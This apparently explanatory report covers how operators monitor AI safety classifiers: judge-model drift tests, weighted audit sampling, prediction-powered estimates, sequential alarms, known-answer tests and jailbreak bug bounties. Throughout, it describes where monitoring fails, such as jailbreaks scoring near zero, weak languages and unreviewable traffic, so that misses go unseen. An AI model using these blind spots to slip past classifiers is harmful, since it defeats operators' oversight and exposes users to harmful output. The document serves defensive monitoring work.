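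Updates change how models judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of language models that graded essays. All five updates changed how severely the model graded, and four measurably changed its agreement with human graders, some for the better and some for the worse. The operator can't assume a newer version will be stricter or more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an update to a Mistral model after which 93% of its scores had the same value, so no threshold could separate the items that received that score.

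To distinguish the two kinds of change, Li has the current reviewing model repeatedly score a fixed set of items with human labels. Changes in the product or its traffic can't affect these scores, because the items never change. If the gap between the model's scores and the human labels widens or narrows, the reviewing model must have changed. Li runs one betting test on this gap and another on live traffic:

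- If only the live test raises an alarm, the software blames the product.
- If the fixed-item test raises an alarm before the live test or soon after it, the software blames the reviewing model.

Li tested this on two real changes to a reviewing model. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the software correctly identified the reviewing model as the cause in all 60 runs. The other made the scoring instructions stricter, which also caused false alarms on live traffic. The software identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset, where scores changed more. By contrast, a common method that repeatedly runs an ordinary statistical test on recent scores raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

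The fixed items have to reveal a change in the reviewing model quickly, or the live test will raise an alarm first and the operator will blame the product. If the classifier and the reviewing model change at about the same time, the software attributes the change only to the reviewing model, so the operator still has to check the classifier. Li's experiments measured the quality of answers and summaries, where low scores are common. A fixed set for a safety classifier would need many harmful items, including disguised ones, because a change that affects only disguised requests would not show up on blunt ones.

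## How should scarce human labels and known-answer tests be used?

An operator with few reviewers should have them spend much of their time on the passed requests that the classifier scored highest, because misses are usually most common there. The reviewers should also keep reading some randomly chosen requests, because a few misses score close to zero.

Suppose the invented service's recall has fallen to 80%, so its classifier passes 994,205 requests a day, including 200 harmful ones. Suppose also that 150 of those harmful requests are in the top-scoring 1% of passed requests. Reviewers who read 500 requests a day, chosen at random from that 1%, find about 7.5 harmful ones a day. If they choose the 500 at random from all passed requests, they find about one every ten days.

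### Undoing the uneven sampling

Reviewers who read more of the high-scoring requests will find more misses, but the raw count exaggerates how common misses are. To correct for this, the operator gives each request a weight equal to the number of requests it stands for:

| Passed requests | Number | Misses | Audits per day | Misses found per day | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring 1% | 9,942 | 150 | 500 | 7.5 | 19.9 |
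| Other 99% | 984,263 | 50 | 500 | 0.025 | 1,969 |

If reviewers find eight misses in the top band and none elsewhere, the estimate for that day is 8 × 19.9, or about 159 misses. Ignoring the weights and scaling up from eight misses in 1,000 audits would give an estimate of almost 8,000.

The estimate is right on average, but each miss found among the low-scoring requests adds 1,969 to it. Reviewers find one about every 40 days, so the operator should average the lower band over a month or more but can report the top band daily. Someone should also recheck every miss found in the lower band, since one mistaken label would count as 1,969 misses.

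To calculate recall, the operator also needs the number of harmful requests the classifier caught. Estimating this takes few labels, because harm is common among flagged requests. If reviewers label 500 of the day's 5,795 flags and find 69 harmful, the classifier caught an estimated 800 harmful requests. With 200 missed, recall is 80%.

Sampling by score can detect a fall in recall much sooner. Suppose the top band also held three-quarters of the misses before recall fell, so that reviewers found an average of 1.9 misses a day there. Their chance of finding ten or more in two days was then about 0.6%, but at 80% recall it is 93%. The random audits described earlier needed 27 days, and twice as many labels a day, for a 79% chance of detecting the same fall.

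### Misses that score near zero

That calculation assumes the new misses score just below the threshold. The attacks that fooled DeBERTa in Leong's experiment scored about 0.01, the same as harmless requests. If all 150 extra misses on the invented service scored that low, reviewers of the top band would still find 1.9 misses a day and see no change.

Reviewers of the other 99% of requests might detect the fall. Misses there would rise from 12.5 to 162.5 a day, and 500 random audits a day would find one about every 12 days instead of every 157. The chance of finding two or more in 30 days would be 71%, compared with 2% before the fall. This is slow, but an operator who dropped the random audits to read more high-scoring requests would never find these attacks by auditing.

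### Each language separately

A classifier that is weak in a language tends to give harmful requests in that language low scores, so few of them reach the top band. Suppose the invented service gets 20,000 requests a day in Ukrainian, 20 of them are harmful, and the classifier misses ten, all with low scores. If reviewers audited 500 of the service's low-scoring requests a day, they would find one of these misses about every 200 days.

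The operator can instead rank the Ukrainian requests separately by classifier score. The top 1% is about 200 requests, and if they contain half the misses, a reviewer who reads all 200 will find five misses a day. Doing this for 20 languages would take 4,000 labels a day, but the operator could cover one language a day in rotation. If the classifier detects almost no harm in a language, ranking by its scores won't help find the misses, and only random audits will work.

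### How platforms measure prevalence

Large platforms already use this kind of sampling, mainly to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta has people label a sample of views, sampling more heavily where violations are likely, for example in Groups if violations are more common there than in the Feed. It publishes the result as a 95% range but doesn't give the sample size.

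Google's *Transparency Report* describes how YouTube sends a sample of views to reviewers and combines their decisions. Outsiders need access to company records to check such methods. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says that the company gave an outside advisory group confidential details of its sampling and labelling. Google hired the statistician Arnold Barnett to examine YouTube's method, which he called "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021).

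Pinterest has published the most detail. Instead of dividing content into bands, it gives each item a selection weight that rises smoothly with its score:

weight = views × (score + a small constant)

The constant gives even items with very low scores a chance of selection. Items without a score get the day's median, so new content isn't left out. If p is an item's selection probability and its label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

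prevalence = Σ (views × label / p) / Σ (views / p)

Both sums run over the sampled items. Dividing by p serves the same purpose as the weights in the table above. In three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations per sample as when they sampled by views alone. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day per policy area, mostly with a language model. It can typically detect relative changes of 5.0% to 6.5% between one week's average and another's.

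Relying too heavily on the scores when choosing a sample makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, and 20% of the sampled items were violations as a result. But the uncertainty range was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights.

They also simulated a model whose scores had become much worse at separating violations from other content. The estimate was still right to within 0.3% on average, but its uncertainty range widened by 63%. Staying accurate when the scores get worse is valuable for monitoring a safety classifier, because the operator is using the classifier's own scores to look for its failures.

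As noted earlier, prevalence doesn't measure recall. The share of enforcement actions that were correct doesn't either, because it covers only content the platform acted on, and recall also depends on what the platform missed. Meta reports that this share averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

### Correcting a model's labels with people's

A reviewing model can label far more requests than people can, but its mistakes bias the count. Prediction-powered estimation measures that bias on a random sample and removes it:

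estimate = average proxy label over all items + average of (human label − proxy label) over the sample

Suppose a reviewing model reads all 9,942 requests in the invented service's top band and marks 200 as harmful. People then label a random 500 of them. The model marked ten of those 500 as harmful. People mark eight, including seven of the model's ten and one the model did not mark. The average difference is (8 − 10) / 500, or −0.4%. Applied to the whole band, this lowers the model's count by about 40, which gives an estimate of 160 misses, compared with a true number of 150.

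The human labels alone would give an estimate of 159 misses, almost the same as the combined estimate, but with a standard error of about 55 misses instead of about 40. Matching the combined estimate's precision with human labels alone would take nearly twice as many labels.

The correction works however inaccurate the reviewing model is, but an inaccurate model can increase the uncertainty of the estimate. The reviewing model in the earlier example read all the passed requests and produced 994 false finds alongside 180 real ones. It disagrees with a correct human label on 1,014 requests a day, five times the number of misses. Estimating such a large correction from a sample introduces more error than the model's labels remove, so the operator would do better with human labels alone.

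The operator can reduce this problem by multiplying the proxy labels by a number below 1 in both parts of the formula. In this example the best multiplier is about 0.15, which gives an estimate with at most 14% less variance than the human-only estimate. So for rare harms, the reviewing model's false positive rate largely determines whether its labels are worth using.

### Alarms based on a few labels

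The same idea can speed up an alarm for lost accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the lowest plausible current error rate with the highest plausible old one. Their method needs human labels, but these can arrive late or in batches. In one experiment, they tested the alarm by adding three levels of fog to photographs. Only the densest fog triggered it consistently, because the lighter levels increased the error rate too little.

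Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) added proxy labels to this method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. At each step, their monitor receives a few human-labelled items and a larger number labelled by another model. It then applies the same alarm rule to the prediction-powered estimate of the error rate.

The operator sets a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the method stays within it however long monitoring continues. Zhang and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about the proxy labels' quality or how traffic changes. But the proof requires that the human labels are correct, that the labelled items are a random sample of the traffic at each step, and that the software chooses the multiplier for the proxy labels using only earlier data.

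They tested it with one human label and 15 proxy labels per step:

| Experiment | Error rate passes the allowed level | Alarm with proxy labels | Alarm with human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Questions that become too hard for a language model | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The proxy labels therefore cut the delay by 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second. A method that used no human labels never raised an alarm in the first experiment. Better proxies led to earlier alarms. In the second experiment, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and at step 509 with the weakest model. But proxy labels can lengthen the delay if they don't track the real errors closely enough.

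These savings are modest, and the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a live service. None of the experiments involved a safety classifier. One human label for every 15 unlabelled requests would also require 62,500 human labels a day on the invented service.

The monitor is also slow to raise an alarm after a long good record, because it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the invented service's classifier misses 5% of harmful requests for 200 days and 20% from then on, and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 points. Even with perfect measurement, the average doesn't reach the 10% limit until 100 days after the change.

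As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a 1% error rate, false alarms are at least 100 steps apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another method to the same problem and shows that the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error. An operator would therefore detect a fall in recall to 50% much sooner than a fall to 90%.

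### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the operator sends a prepared harmful request through the live service, as a user would, and checks that the system blocks and logs it. The operator already knows the correct result, so nobody has to label anything. The test covers the whole path from the user to the classifier and back, whereas running the classifier on stored examples covers only the classifier.

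If an operator sends test requests that a working classifier always blocks, even one getting through is evidence of a fault. Suppose a software fault makes 16% of requests skip the classifier at random, which cuts recall from 95% to about 80%. Ten test requests have an 83% chance of exposing the fault, and 27 have a 99% chance. An operator could send all 27 within a minute, while random audits would take about a month to detect the same loss.

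The test requests must take the same route as real ones, or they will miss gaps like the one on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. They should also come from ordinary accounts. If the software treats the operator's test accounts differently, the tests may pass while users' requests go unchecked, or fail while users' requests are checked properly.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic writes that it would consider it worse if its output classifiers were down and harmful questions got answered than if a universal jailbreak were available for a time. This makes sense, because people could get harmful answers during such an outage without any skill.

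The examples have to match what the classifier is supposed to block. Anthropic reports that its classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions related to dangerous knowledge, and that it doesn't expect them to block every question. WMDP's creators left out the most dangerous questions to avoid spreading them. Operators therefore need to write some of their own examples, and should include long prompts, tool outputs and every language they serve. A few harmless examples are also useful, since a broken classifier may block everything.

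Like any fixed test set, known-answer tests can't reveal an attack that nobody has thought to include.

### Bug bounties and outside reports

People who search for weaknesses can find attacks that prepared tests miss. Anthropic's bug bounty has paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality and how many kinds of question it works on. Anthropic estimates that the top reward comes to $520 an hour if a skilled tester needs 50 hours. It also pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

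Each confirmed report labels a request that the classifier missed. But the operator can't calculate a miss rate from the number of reports, because that number also depends on how many people are searching, how skilled they are and how much the operator pays. If reports rise from two a month to six, the classifier may have become worse, or the operator may have tripled the reward. A month without reports could mean that the classifier is strong or that the testers have lost interest. Anthropic therefore planned to track how many testers were active and to look for signs that jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere than it paid for them.

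A report of a technique that evades the classifier is more informative if the operator can search stored traffic for it. If reviewers confirm that 3,000 requests in the past 30 days used the technique successfully, the classifier missed an average of at least 100 harmful requests a day. The operator still doesn't know how many harmful requests evaded the classifier through other techniques.

Reported attacks also make good test examples. Anthropic ran two classifier systems on successful attacks from an earlier bounty. The older system blocked 93.1% and the newer one 98.3%. These results are useful for comparing the two systems, but they are weak evidence of recall on live traffic, because the testers had written the attacks to get past an earlier version.

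### Requests that people can't review

Privacy rules can prevent reviewers from reading some of the traffic, so estimates based on their labels apply only to the rest. Meta's prevalence estimates exclude private messages, and some AI companies' customers don't allow the operator to read or keep their requests. Suppose 30% of the invented service's harmful requests come from customers whose data it doesn't retain. If recall is 45% on those requests and 95% on the rest, overall recall is 80%, but even a perfect audit of the retained requests would give 95%.

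The operator can still send known-answer tests through those customers' configurations, because it wrote the test requests itself. The tests would reveal a classifier that was off or broken, but not a new attack that those customers' users had found. To detect such attacks, the operator would have to ask the customers to review samples themselves.

Reviewers also disagree. Dobi and colleagues compared reviewers' labels with policy experts' labels in two policy areas. The majority vote of three reviewers had an F1 score 3.4 points higher than a single reviewer's in one area and 2.7 points higher in the other. Language models varied even more, with recall in one of the areas ranging from 14 points below a single reviewer's to 4 points above it.

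Having three people label each request would cut the number of requests they could cover by two-thirds. Getting extra opinions only on requests that the first reviewer marked as harmful would remove many false positives and add only a handful of labels a day, but it would miss harmful requests that the first reviewer marked as harmless.

A change in how reviewers label samples can also look like a change in the classifier. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to better reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. If reviewers had relabelled some of the previous quarter's sample under the new workflow, Meta could have measured how much of the rise came from the labelling.

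Some requests need reviewers with rare skills. Meta says its enforcement covers many more languages than its prevalence sample does, so its prevalence figures may not reflect how well it enforces its rules in the languages outside the sample. For requests about weapons, a reviewer has to know whether a laboratory procedure is routine or dangerous. If each label took an expert ten minutes, 500 labels a day would take 83 hours, or about ten full-time experts. General reviewers can reduce the load by discarding plainly harmless requests, but they may also discard a dangerous request that looks like ordinary chemistry, so the experts should also read a random sample of the discarded requests.
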